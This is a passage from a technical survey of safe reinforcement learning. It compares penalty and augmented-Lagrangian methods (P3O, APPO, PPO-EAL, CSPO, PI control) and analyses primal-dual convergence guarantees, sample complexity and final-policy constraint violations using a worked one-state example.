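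At λ* = 1, the ordinary Lagrangian has the same value for every p. The quadratic term gives L_σ a unique maximum at p = 0.4 for any positive σ. When the policy is a neural network, σ may have to exceed some threshold before the quadratic term's curvature in the parameters outweighs unfavourable curvature from the other terms. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) shows that the added curvature is present only while the effective multiplier is positive. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies the augmented Lagrangian to the convergence of the final policy, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses it with a multiplier that varies by state.

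Papers often call this property "exactness at finite σ", which can mislead because the solution is exact only when λ is also correct. With a wrong λ, a violation of (λ* − λ)/σ remains. The survey *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025) notes that quadratic penalties often have no finite threshold for exactness, while penalties proportional to the size of the violation usually have one, even with the multiplier fixed at zero.

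### P3O and the linear penalty

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses such a penalty and has no multiplier. Starting from the current policy π_k, it maximises

E[A_r] − κ max(0, E[A_c] + (1 − γ)(J_c(π_k) − d)),

where the averages are over the new policy's actions and κ is a fixed weight. The expression inside the maximum is the new policy's predicted violation, scaled by 1 − γ.

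In the one-state example, the objective amounts to p − κ max(0, p − 0.4). The best policy is p = 0.4 for any κ above 1 and p = 1 for any κ below 1. At κ = 1, every p from 0.4 to 1 is optimal. So κ has to exceed the unknown λ*, but a very large κ can make updates overshoot, because the weight on cost jumps from 0 to κ as the policy crosses the limit. With κ = 20 and a policy step size of 0.1, a single update from just above the limit would send p to 0. PPO's clipping limits this overshoot but does not remove it. With κ = 1.1 and the same step size, each update would reduce the violation by only 0.01.

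*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) smooths the corner with a penalty function that equals x above the limit and α(e^(x/α) − 1) below it, where x is the violation. A policy just within the limit still gains a little by lowering its cost further. The smoothing also makes the penalty less exact. If κ multiplies this function in the example, the best policy is p = 0.4 − α log κ, or 0.33 at κ = 2 and α = 0.1.

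### Penalising only positive violations

Some recent methods keep the multiplier but apply the quadratic term only above the limit:

J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (σ/2) max(0, J_c − d)².

This objective looks like L_σ but behaves differently below the limit. At λ = 1 in the example, the penalty rules out p above 0.4, but every p from 0 to 0.4 gives the same value, 0.4. The best policy therefore scores no higher than one that never chooses A. With λ slightly above 1, the objective is highest at p = 0.

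During training, λ keeps falling while the cost is below the limit, so the cost eventually rises back to the limit. In the oscillator picture, the one-sided penalty adds friction only during the half of each cycle when the cost is over the limit. This is enough to shrink the cycle in the example, but it doesn't slow a policy whose cost is falling further below the limit.

### Estimating the penalty from one batch

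The gradient of the quadratic term is σ(J_c − d)∇J_c, a product of two expectations. An algorithm normally estimates both from the same episodes, so their errors are correlated. A batch with unusually many costly episodes tends to overestimate both the cost and the size of its gradient, so the product is biased even when the estimate of each factor is unbiased.

In the example with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), suppose the gradient estimate is each episode's cost times the slope of its log-probability, averaged over a batch of n episodes. The product of the measured violation and this estimate is then too large by p(1 − p)²/n on average. At p = 0.4 with ten episodes, this bias has the same effect as a true violation of 0.06. Subtracting the average cost from each episode's cost, as advantage estimates do, cuts this to 0.02. Larger batches reduce the bias proportionally, and estimating the two factors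 from separate batches eliminates it but requires more data. PPO-Lagrangian has a weaker form of the same bias because its updated λ already contains η_λ times the batch's measured violation.

Taking the positive part of a noisy estimate also biases it upward. For a policy exactly at the limit, the measured violation averages zero, but its positive part averages 0.06 over batches of ten episodes. One-sided penalties therefore push such a policy below the limit. In the full augmented Lagrangian at λ = 1 and σ = 1, the positive part changes the estimate only when the violation is below −1, which no batch in the example can reach, so this bias does not arise.

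### APPO

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the full augmented Lagrangian into PPO. APPO predicts the violation of a new policy from the current policy's measured cost and the cost advantages,

φ(π) = J_c(π_k) − d + E[A_c]/(1 − γ),

and maximises

E[A_r] − (σ/2) [max(0, λ/σ + φ(π))² − λ²/σ²].

Both averages use PPO's clipped probability ratios, with the clipping reversed for costs so that the cost estimate tends to be too high. Because φ changes with every gradient step, the effective multiplier does too, even between updates of λ. The multiplier update is λ ← max(0, λ + σ(J_c − d)).

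APPO starts with a modest σ and multiplies it by a constant whenever the absolute value of max(J_c − d, −λ/σ) exceeds 1/σ. Dai and colleagues show that this quantity is about (λ* − λ)/σ near the solution, so the rule raises σ when λ is more than about one unit from λ*. The rule therefore depends on the scales of reward and cost, because one unit is a lot if λ* is 0.1 but very little if it is 100. σ never decreases, and it is both the penalty coefficient and the multiplier's step size, so a long run of violations makes λ more volatile.

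The experiments cover eight tasks from three benchmarks. All four methods in the table kept their average cost within the limit, so the rewards are directly comparable.

| Task | Usual update | PID | P3O | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 998 | 1,039 | 1,054 | 1,063 |
| Humanoid Run | 4,954 | 4,990 | 4,864 | 4,989 |
| Ball Circle | 728 | 761 | 611 | 768 |
| Car Circle | 1,240 | 1,205 | 1,055 | 1,263 |
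| Point Goal | 16.2 | 11.3 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Car Goal | 28.1 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 28.1 |
| Point Button | 6.6 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Car Button | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

APPO earned the highest reward or practically tied for it on every task, but on the button tasks the differences are smaller than the uncertainty. On Car Button, APPO's reward was 2.2 ± 2.4 and its cost was 23.9 ± 52.3 against a limit of 25, so the average cost is little evidence of whether any one run was safe.

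A separate test supports keeping the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tuned several methods on Point Goal with a cost limit of 50, then ran them with the same settings at a limit of 25. APPO controlled the cost at both limits, but P3O and a version of APPO without the multiplier did not adapt as well. The violation under a pure quadratic penalty is λ*/σ, and λ* generally changes with the limit, so a σ that suits one limit may not suit another.

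### PPO-EAL

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use the one-sided form with PPO and allow several constraints, each with its own multiplier. A variant, PPO-EAL-m, updates each multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_c − d) + k_d(J_c − J_c,old)),

where J_c,old is the cost at the previous update. The paper calls the last term a derivative or momentum term. But λ accumulates these changes, and changes in cost add up to the cost itself, so as long as λ stays positive the term acts as proportional control with gain k_d. It adds friction, unlike ordinary momentum, which removes it.

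The paper's exactness theorem does not hold for the objective it uses. The theorem states that for λ near λ* and a large enough σ, any policy that satisfies the limit and is a stationary point of the objective meets the optimality conditions of the constrained problem. In the one-state example with λ = 1, the policy with p = 0.2 satisfies the limit and is a stationary point, but it earns only half the best reward. The proof eliminates a slack variable from the quadratic term alone, although it also appears in the multiplier term. The convergence theorem assumes that gradient estimates are unbiased apart from a bounded PPO error. It also assumes that wherever the training dynamics settle, the policy satisfies the limit and complementary slackness, which is much of what a convergence proof should establish.

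The experiments limit how often a robot exceeds a physical threshold, such as a joint speed. On a simulated arm that had to reach target poses, PPO-EAL earned a reward of 35.4, APPO 33.8 and PPO-Lagrangian 18.7. PPO-EAL slightly exceeded one of its two limits at the end of training, while PPO-EAL-m met both and earned 33.7. On a four-legged robot with limits on joint position, joint speed and torque, PPO-Lagrangian met all three and earned 27.1, compared with 27.6 for PPO-EAL-m. APPO exceeded the speed and torque limits.

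Those locomotion figures come from one random seed. Over five seeds, PPO-EAL strictly met all three limits in one run and PPO-EAL-m in two, so the headline results are better than a user should expect. The default σ was no larger than the multiplier's step size, so the penalty added no more to the effective multiplier than one extra dual update would. The theorem requires a much larger coefficient. With coefficients 10 and 20 times as large as the default, the robot still met the limits at the end of training, but at 50 and 100 times it broke one of them. Ding, Gao and colleagues attribute the violations to amplified estimation noise and to a k_d they did not retune.

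They also trained a robot arm in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, then ran it on hardware 20 times without further training. PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% of trials and plain PPO in 30%. Among successful trials, the average peak contact force was 53 newtons for PPO, 29 for PPO-EAL and 22 for PPO-EAL-m. All three averages exceed the 15-newton threshold used in training, but the constraint limited how often the force could pass that threshold, not its peak. Since plain PPO had no constraint, the test supports training with a force limit but doesn't show that this way of enforcing it is better than other Lagrangian methods.

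### CSPO and the slope of the constraint

The right penalty coefficient depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect the cost, just as the critical gain K_P does. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, measures this slope and adjusts for it. If the violation g is locally linear in the parameters θ, the shortest step that brings the cost back to the limit is

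Δθ = −g∇g / ‖∇g‖².

CSPO turns a fraction α of this step, with α between 0 and 1, into a one-sided penalty. The policy maximises

E[A_r] − λg − (α/2) w max(0, g)², with w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm computes w once per batch and holds it fixed while the policy takes its gradient steps. The effective multiplier is λ + αw max(0, g), and λ follows the usual dual update with its own step size.

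In the example with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and α = 0.3, the cost has slope 0.24 in θ at p = 0.6, and the penalty adds 1.04 to the multiplier. At p = 0.9, the slope is 0.09 and the penalty adds 18.5. In the oscillator equation, the penalty contributes friction of αw‖∇g‖² along the cost gradient, which is about α whatever the slope. By contrast, a fixed σ contributes about one-seventeenth as much friction at a slope of 0.24 as at a slope of 1.

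Dividing by an estimated gradient makes w sensitive to estimation error. Noise makes the squared length of the estimate too large on average, so w tends to be too small when costs are rare and the estimate is poor. If the estimate is close to zero, w becomes huge. CSPO therefore clips w and smooths it across batches. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisation may be less effective when costs are sparse or discontinuous.

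In tests on nine robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per task, CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all of them. On the four navigation tasks, it earned the most reward of any method within the limit. It also beat PPO-Lagrangian, PID and APPO on four of the five locomotion tasks. The exception was HalfCheetah, where PID earned a reward of 2,798 at a cost of 24.2, and CSPO earned 2,008 at a cost of 15.5.

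The paper also introduces three measures of how an algorithm recovers from violations:

- Violation frequency is the share of training epochs over the limit, counted after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it.

The table gives the average time to safety in epochs.

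| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| PointButton | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| CarGoal | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

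Both methods with a quadratic penalty recovered faster than the other two on nearly every task, as expected from the damping argument. The gap between CSPO and APPO was much smaller, and APPO was faster on three tasks.

Time to safety can make a policy that repeatedly crosses the limit for short periods look better than it is, so it needs to be read alongside the number of violations. CSPO had fewer violations than APPO on all nine tasks, from 13 versus 129 on Hopper to 117 versus 135 on CarGoal. Reward preservation was close to 1 for most methods, so it hardly distinguishes them.

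These results do not isolate the effect of dividing by the slope. Belouadah and colleagues note that CSPO without the division resembles APPO, but APPO also has a two-sided penalty and ties the multiplier's step size to σ. They also chose α separately for locomotion (0.85) and navigation (0.3), while APPO used one coefficient throughout. Setting α automatically, in proportion to the constraint violation, controlled costs about as well as a fixed α but did not consistently yield higher reward.

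### When PI control is an augmented Lagrangian method

A proportional term in the multiplier update adds the same damping as a quadratic penalty. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that for equality constraints the two methods produce identical policies. Suppose each round takes one gradient step on L_σ, using the multiplier λ_t + σg_t, and then adds η_λ g_{t+1} to λ. Call the multiplier that the policy step uses μ_{t+1} = λ_t + σg_t. It changes by

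μ_{t+1} − μ_t = (λ_t − λ_{t−1}) + σ(g_t − g_{t−1}) = η_λ g_t + σ(g_t − g_{t−1}),

which is the PI update with K_I = η_λ and K_P = σ. With matching starting values, the two algorithms feed the same gradients to the policy's optimiser, so the result also holds for Adam. The damped run from p = 0.5 with K_P = 2 in the one-state example, in which no multiplier reached zero, is thus also a run of the augmented Lagrangian method with σ = 2.

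With inequality constraints, the policies can differ because the PI update restricts the multiplier to non-negative values once per round, while the augmented Lagrangian method does so twice. In this case, the theorem shows only that both methods are locally stable at the same solutions. It assumes strict complementary slackness, meaning that each constraint either has a positive multiplier or is satisfied with strict inequality.

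The equivalence gives PI control a local convergence guarantee that it previously lacked. At a solution of a non-convex problem, the ordinary Lagrangian can curve the wrong way, so plain gradient updates move away from the solution. A large enough K_P corrects the curvature along the cost gradient. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that, with such a K_P and small step sizes, PI control converges locally at a geometric rate to every strict local solution that meets standard regularity conditions. Neural networks often fail the strictness condition because many parameter settings can represent the same policy. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, and the paper's experiments use only small synthetic problems without reinforcement learning.

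A larger gap between the theorem and practice is that PPO takes several policy steps per batch, and the equivalence covers only the first. After that step, PI control keeps the multiplier fixed, while the augmented Lagrangian keeps adjusting it as the predicted cost changes. In the one-state example with a multiplier of 0.9, PI control drives p to 1 with enough policy steps, whereas the augmented Lagrangian with λ = 0.9 and σ = 1 settles at p = 0.5. PID control as Stooke and colleagues built it into PPO is therefore a different algorithm from APPO, even with matching gains. The equivalence also fails for methods that use second derivatives of the objective, because the two objectives have the same gradient but different curvature. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in both cases.

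The equivalence also explains why a very large K_P or σ slows learning. The penalty adds curvature σ‖∇J_c‖² along the cost gradient and none in other directions. Suppose the one-state policy had a second parameter q that affected only the reward, through a term −½q². For a fixed λ, a policy step size of 1/σ removes the error in p in one step, and any step size above 2/σ makes p diverge. With a step size of 1/σ, q gets 100 times closer to its best value in 44 steps at σ = 10, but takes 458 steps at σ = 100.

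The multiplier slows down too unless its step size rises along with σ. With both step sizes at 0.1 in the one-state example, a small violation eventually shrinks by about 7% per update at σ = 2, but by only 1% at σ = 10, because the penalty holds the policy so close to the limit that each update barely changes λ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest starting with a moderate K_P and raising it when violations stop shrinking, a standard schedule for augmented Lagrangians. In reinforcement learning, a noisy cost estimate can trigger such an increase while the policy is still improving.

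## Convergence of the average policy

Controllers and penalties reduce oscillation around a solution, but they do not show whether the basic primal-dual loop finds the right one. Early proofs show that the loop eventually converges to some point if the multiplier is updated slowly enough. A stronger result from 2020 proves convergence to a global optimum and gives a rate, but only for the average of all the policies produced during training.

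### Slow multipliers and fixed points

Borkar's 2005 analysis, which Tessler and colleagues adapted for RCPO, rests on step sizes that shrink at different speeds. After k updates the critic, policy and multiplier might have step sizes of k^(−0.6), k^(−0.8) and k^(−1). Each sequence adds up to infinity, so no variable stops short of its destination. The squares have a finite sum, so the effect of noise dies out. The policy's step size becomes negligible next to the critic's, and the multiplier's becomes negligible next to the policy's. The proof then treats the slower variables as fixed:

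1. The critic learns while the policy and λ hardly move. Each exact critic update would bring its estimates closer to the true penalised values, so the critic converges to those values.
2. The policy has an accurate critic and an almost constant λ. It climbs the gradient of the Lagrangian and settles at a local maximum, θ(λ).
3. The multiplier faces a policy that has already responded to it. It rises or falls with J_c − d at θ(λ) until the violation is zero or λ reaches a bound.

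With probability 1, all three variables converge to a fixed point. The fixed point may be only a local solution, and the proof gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that without their condition on the local minima of the cost, the method may stop at a policy that exceeds the cost limit. The constraint then acts only as a penalty on cost, with a weight of at most λ_max.

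The argument also assumes that θ(λ) changes continuously with λ. This assumption fails in the one-state example because the best response jumps at λ* = 1, and p keeps cycling even with slower multiplier updates.

Practical runs rarely follow the prescribed step-size schedule. In RCPO's robot experiments, the multiplier's step size decayed by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹ per update, which is at most 0.1% over a million steps, so its ratio to the policy's step size was effectively constant.

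Paternain and colleagues combined the slow-multiplier view with their zero duality gap. Suppose a learning algorithm always finds a policy within δ of the best Lagrangian value for the current λ. Dual descent then needs at most

(λ_0 − λ*)² / (2η_λε)

updates to bring the dual function within ε + δ + η_λB/2 of the best allowed reward, where B is the largest possible squared violation. Making the last term as small as ε requires η_λ to shrink with ε, so the number of updates grows as 1/ε². In the one-state example with λ_0 = 0 and η_λ = ε = 0.1, the bound is 50 updates. But it concerns only the value of D, not the policy.

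### The natural policy gradient method

Ding and colleagues proved a global result for a method that updates both variables at every step. It replaces the ordinary policy gradient with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. The Fisher information matrix,

F(θ) = E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ ],

converts between the two measures, and the policy update becomes

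θ ← θ + η_θ F(θ)† ∇_θ L(π_θ, λ),

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse when F has none.

The main theorem covers policies stored as a table with one parameter per state-action pair, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The matrix then cancels most of the gradient formula, leaving

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) × exp( η_θ(A_r − λ_tA_c)/(1−γ) ) / Z_t(s),

where A_r and A_c are the current policy's advantages and Z_t(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier update is the usual one with a cap:

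λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η_λ(J_c(π_t) − d), restricted to the interval from 0 to Λ = 2/((1−γ)ξ).

With p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) in the one-state example, a natural gradient step adds η_θ(1 − λ) to θ. An ordinary gradient step has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which makes it about 100 times smaller at p = 0.99. The natural gradient therefore doesn't stall near p = 0 or p = 1. Starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0 with η_θ = 1, one natural gradient step raises p to 0.73, while one ordinary step raises it to 0.56.

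### Why the average converges

The proof bounds the errors of the two updates separately and then adds the bounds. The violation at update t is g_t = J_c(π_t) − d.

On the policy side, the performance difference lemma says that the gap in total reward between two policies equals the average advantage of the better policy's actions, divided by 1 − γ, where the advantages are those of the worse policy and the average runs over states that the better one visits. Apply this to the penalised reward r − λ_tc, with π* as the comparison policy. The update rule expresses each advantage through log(π_{t+1}/π_t) and log Z_t, so the gap in penalised reward is

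(1/η_θ) × E[ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) + log Z_t ].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the current action probabilities are from those of π*. In the sum over T updates, the intermediate divergences cancel, so the sum is at most the first divergence. This is at most log|A| if the starting policy chooses uniformly among |A| actions.

The log Z_t terms need another step. Ding and colleagues show that each is at most a constant times the policy's improvement in penalised reward at that update. Neither reward nor cost has to improve on its own. The reward improvements telescope as well, and the cost improvements nearly do, because λ changes by at most η_λ/(1−γ) per update. Since π* respects the limit, the result is

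average of [ J_r(π*) − J_r(π_t) + λ_tg_t ] ≤ log|A|/(η_θT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2η_λ/(1−γ)³.

On the multiplier side, pick any fixed λ between 0 and Λ and follow the squared distance from λ_t to it. Restricting λ_t to the interval never moves it away from a point inside, so

(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² + 2η_λg_t(λ_t − λ) + η_λ²g_t².

This also telescopes. With λ_0 = 0 and violations of at most 1/(1−γ) in size,

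average of [ (λ − λ_t)g_t ] ≤ λ²/(2η_λT) + η_λ/(2(1−γ)²).

Adding the two inequalities cancels λ_tg_t, the term that couples the updates. With R the average reward and G the average violation over all T policies, what remains is

J_r(π*) − R + λG ≤ E_T + λ²/(2η_λT),

where E_T collects the terms that do not depend on λ. The inequality holds for every λ in the interval, so the proof can choose λ afterwards.

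Setting λ = 0 removes the violation term and leaves a bound on the reward gap. To bound the violation, suppose G is positive and set λ = Λ. The reward gap may be negative, because policies that exceed the limit can earn more than π*. But λ* bounds the extra reward per unit of violation, so the gap is at least −λ*G and the left side is at least (Λ − λ*)G. The interval is wide enough that Λ ≥ 2λ*, so G is at most 2/Λ times the right side. This step treats R and G as the results of a single policy, which exists because the average of occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy.

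The terms with η_λ grow with the step size, while λ²/(2η_λT) shrinks with it. Choosing η_λ = 2(1−γ)/√T balances them, and with η_θ = 2 log|A| the theorem gives

reward gap ≤ 7 / ((1−γ)²√T),

average violation ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)²√T).

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. The corresponding theorem for ordinary gradient steps on the action probabilities has a rate of only 1/T^(1/4) and a constant that grows with both numbers. It also requires a starting policy that earns at least as much reward as π*.

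### What the rate means in practice

In the one-state example the margin is ξ = 0.4, so after 10,000 updates the theorem guarantees a reward gap of at most 0.07 and an average violation of at most 0.066. The actual average policy does better than these bounds. With step sizes η_θ = 1.39 and η_λ = 0.02, λ cycles between 0 and about 2. In each cycle p stays close to 1 for about 167 updates and close to 0 for about 250. The average probability of choosing A is therefore about 0.4, although very few individual policies are near that value. Lu and colleagues plot similar oscillations for the same method on a problem with two actions.

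The theorem thus applies to a mixture policy, which draws one of the T policies at random for each run, or to the single policy with the averaged occupancy measure. It does not apply to the final policy, which people normally deploy.

The guarantee is also weak when the agent plans far ahead. At γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, and the bound falls to 1 only after about 5 billion updates. These are worst-case figures, and the example suggests they can be very loose, but no practical training run comes close to that many updates.

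The step size η_λ depends on T, so the user has to fix the length of training in advance. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) avoids this with a step size that shrinks as 1/√t, which slows the rate to log T/√T. With a constant step size, its method approaches a neighbourhood of the solution at a rate of 1/T and stays there. The paper notes that an earlier method had the same rates but solved the penalised problem fully at every update. Taking one policy step instead therefore does not worsen the rate.

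Tightening the limit can remove the remaining average violation. Ding and colleagues train with d − δ instead of d, where δ is proportional to the target accuracy ε, which is below half the margin. After a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², the average cost is within the original limit and the average reward is within a constant times ε of the best. In the one-state example, training with a limit of 0.39 lowers the best reward by 0.01.

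### Faster rates with exact values

The dual function D is piecewise linear, and in the one-state example it has a corner at λ*. Methods that use only the slope of such a function cannot in general converge faster than 1/√T, so a faster rate seems impossible here.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, reach log T/T by changing both updates. Their policy maximises reward minus cost weighted by λ + η_λg, where g is the latest violation. This is the effective multiplier of an augmented Lagrangian with σ = η_λ, held fixed while the policy updates. The objective also includes a charge for moving away from the previous policy, measured by KL divergence. The charge vanishes once the policy stops moving, so unlike a bonus for random actions, it does not shift the solution. An inner loop of natural gradient steps solves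 this problem approximately before each change to the multiplier, which follows

λ ← max( −η_λg, λ + η_λg ).

Under the new rule, λ stays positive instead of falling to zero when the policy is well below the limit. Suppose λ = 0.05, η_λ = 1 and p = 0.1 in the one-state example, so g = −0.3. The usual update gives λ = 0, and the next effective multiplier would be −0.3, which would reward the policy for incurring cost. The new rule gives λ = 0.3 and an effective multiplier of zero. It also needs no upper cap on λ, so the user does not have to know ξ.

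On a random problem with 20 states and 10 actions, the average reward gap shrank roughly as T^(−0.9) to T^(−1), compared with T^(−0.5) for the method of Ding and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used one inner step per multiplier update in this test, fewer than their theorem requires.

At γ = 0.99 with two actions and one constraint, the theorem with the faster rate guarantees an average reward within 1 of the optimum after about 400 billion policy steps, compared with 5 billion for the slower method. The faster rate gives the better bound only for errors below about 0.01, or a ten-thousandth of the largest possible reward.

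Another way to deal with the corner in the dual function is to smooth it. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) adds a bonus for random actions and uses accelerated gradient steps on λ. This reaches accuracy ε in about 1/ε updates, measured against the optimum of the problem with the bonus. Liu and colleagues point out that the rate for the original problem is still 1/√T, and that the analysis requires every state to be a possible starting state. This requirement is awkward in safety problems, where some states are too dangerous to start from.

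*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves convergence to the optimal Lagrangian value at a rate of 1/T when the transition probabilities are uncertain. This value can differ from the best reward allowed by the constraints because these problems can have a duality gap.

### How many samples the methods need

The theorems so far assume exact costs and advantages. To estimate them from experience, Ding and colleagues end each run with probability 1 − γ at every step and add up the rewards without discounting. The sum then includes a reward t steps ahead with probability γ^t, so the estimate is correct on average.

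Each policy update uses K such samples and adds an error proportional to 1/√K. Reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² updates with 1/ε² samples each, or 1/ε⁴ samples in total, so ten times the accuracy requires 10,000 times the data. The 2020 version of the analysis gave a total of 1/ε⁶. The improvement for general policies assumes that the Fisher matrix stays safely invertible, which is true for Gaussian policies and some neural policies but not necessarily for tabular softmax policies. Under weaker assumptions, the sampling error shrinks only as 1/K^(1/4), and the total is again 1/ε⁶.

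Liu and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε³ samples because it makes only about 1/ε multiplier updates. They assume a generative model, a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action. They also cite a result of 1/ε² samples for a method that estimates the transition probabilities, which is difficult when there are many states.

The proof's structure makes it easy to combine with other solvers. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) works with any algorithm that nearly solves the penalised problem for the current λ. The policy side is then that algorithm's error, which can grow in proportion to 1 + λ. The multiplier side again bounds the sum for every λ in an interval, and setting λ = 0 gives the reward bound.

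### General policies

A neural network shares its parameters across states, so the natural gradient can no longer adjust each action separately. Ding and colleagues treat it as a regression that looks for weights w such that wᵀ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) predicts the advantage of each action as closely as possible. The weights then give the direction of the policy step. For smooth policy classes the average reward gap is at most

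C/((1−γ)⁵√T) + (1 + 2/ξ)/(1−γ)² × ( √ε_bias + √(κε_est/(1−γ)) ),

where C is a constant for the policy class. The estimation error ε_est comes from fitting the weights to limited data, so more samples reduce it. The factor κ is large if the training data cover the optimal policy's states and actions poorly. The transfer error ε_bias is the mean squared error that the best possible weights make on the states and actions of the optimal policy. It does not shrink with more data or longer training. The average violation has a similar bound.

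This condition is demanding because the multiplying factor is large. At γ = 0.99 and ξ = 10, the factor is 12,000, so keeping the contribution of ε_bias below 1% of the largest reward requires typical prediction errors below 0.0001, for advantages that can be as large as 100. A neural network cannot be expected to be this accurate on a difficult task. The theorem does show that the error of a restricted policy enters as a separate term and does not accumulate over training.

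Ding and colleagues also tested the sample-based method on six speed-limited robots, with three seeds each. It earned more reward than four other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, on Ant and Humanoid at similar constraint cost, but oscillated early in training on Hopper. The learning curves show the performance of the current policy, so they do not test the guarantee for the average policy.

More recent work on general policies includes several guarantees for the final policy, which Lu and colleagues compare in their 2026 paper.

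### The duality gap of a restricted policy class

A restricted class also affects the duality gap. For a class that can imitate any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the bound of Paternain and colleagues depends on how much the imitation error accumulates. Each step adds at most ε to the difference between the state-action distributions of the policy and its imitation, so after t steps the difference is at most (t + 1)ε. With discounting, the occupancy measures therefore differ by at most ε/(1−γ).

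Total reward is the occupancy-weighted reward divided by 1 − γ, so imitation changes it by at most B_rε/(1−γ)², where B_r bounds the reward per step. The total cost changes by at most B_cε/(1−γ)². Now take the best policy for a limit tightened by that amount. Its imitation respects the original limit, and the tightening costs at most λ_ε per unit, where λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for the tighter limit. The dual optimum therefore falls by at most

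(B_r + λ_εB_c) × ε/(1−γ)².

The last factor in their theorem, ε/(1−γ), is correct if rewards and costs are scaled by 1 − γ, but not for the totals J_r and J_c. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until a wrong action ends the run, and every policy in the class takes the wrong action with probability at least ε/2. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the best total in the class is about 67 instead of 100, while the factor in the theorem would allow a loss of only 1.

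Averaging policies can achieve a higher reward within the limit than any single policy in the class. In the one-state example, the duality gap is 0.4 when only p = 0 and p = 1 are allowed. A mixture that uses p = 1 in 40% of runs closes this gap, with a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.4. In general, the minimum of the dual function is the best reward that mixtures over the class can achieve within the limit, so a duality gap matters mainly to someone who wants a single policy.

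### An unknown margin and cancelling violations

To set the cap Λ = 2/((1−γ)ξ), the user must know a margin ξ by which some policy satisfies the constraint. Guessing too high can put the cap below λ*. Suppose action A in the one-state example costs 0.1 instead of 1 and the limit is 0.04. Then λ* = 10, and the true margin of 0.04 gives a cap of 50. A user who guesses ξ = 0.5 gets a cap of 4, which leaves the policy's cost at two and a half times the limit. Guessing too low is safer, since it only raises the cap and weakens the bound on the violation.

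A more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds the average of J_c(π_t) − d, in which a policy below the limit offsets one above it. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes this soft violation from hard violation, which sums only the positive differences. Soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the length of training, but if hard violation grows more slowly than that, so does soft violation.

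In the cycle from the one-state example, about 40% of the policies exceed the limit by 0.6 and the rest are 0.4 below it. These offset each other in the soft violation, which is close to zero, but the hard violation grows by about 0.24 per update for as long as training continues. Offsetting is acceptable for a budget on long-run average cost, such as energy use, but not if every unsafe run can do damage. In that case, tightening the limit hardly helps. With a limit of 0.39, about 39% of the policies would still choose A almost every time, and the hard violation against the original limit would grow by about 0.23 per update.

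## Why the final policy can violate the constraint, and policies that take the multiplier as input

The convergence theorem covers the average of all the policies from training, but users normally deploy the last one. In the one-state example, the last policy is likely either to take A almost every time, with a cost near 1 against a limit of 0.4, or to take it almost never and earn almost no reward. The underlying problem is that no fixed λ makes the right policy the only maximiser of the Lagrangian, and better step sizes or more data would not change that.

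### No fixed weight singles out the solution

In the example, the best policy always takes A when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every p gives the same objective value, so maximizing the objective does not single out the solution, p = 0.4. Knowing λ* = 1 in advance would not help, because the policy gradient, (1 − λ)p(1 − p), is zero everywhere at that value. A policy that starts at p = 0.5 would stay there, which violates the constraint.

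Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are widespread. With λ fixed at λ*, the problem has no constraint, so some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian. The solution of the constrained problem also maximises it at λ*. If that solution has to randomise, the deterministic policy ties with it but does not solve the constrained problem.

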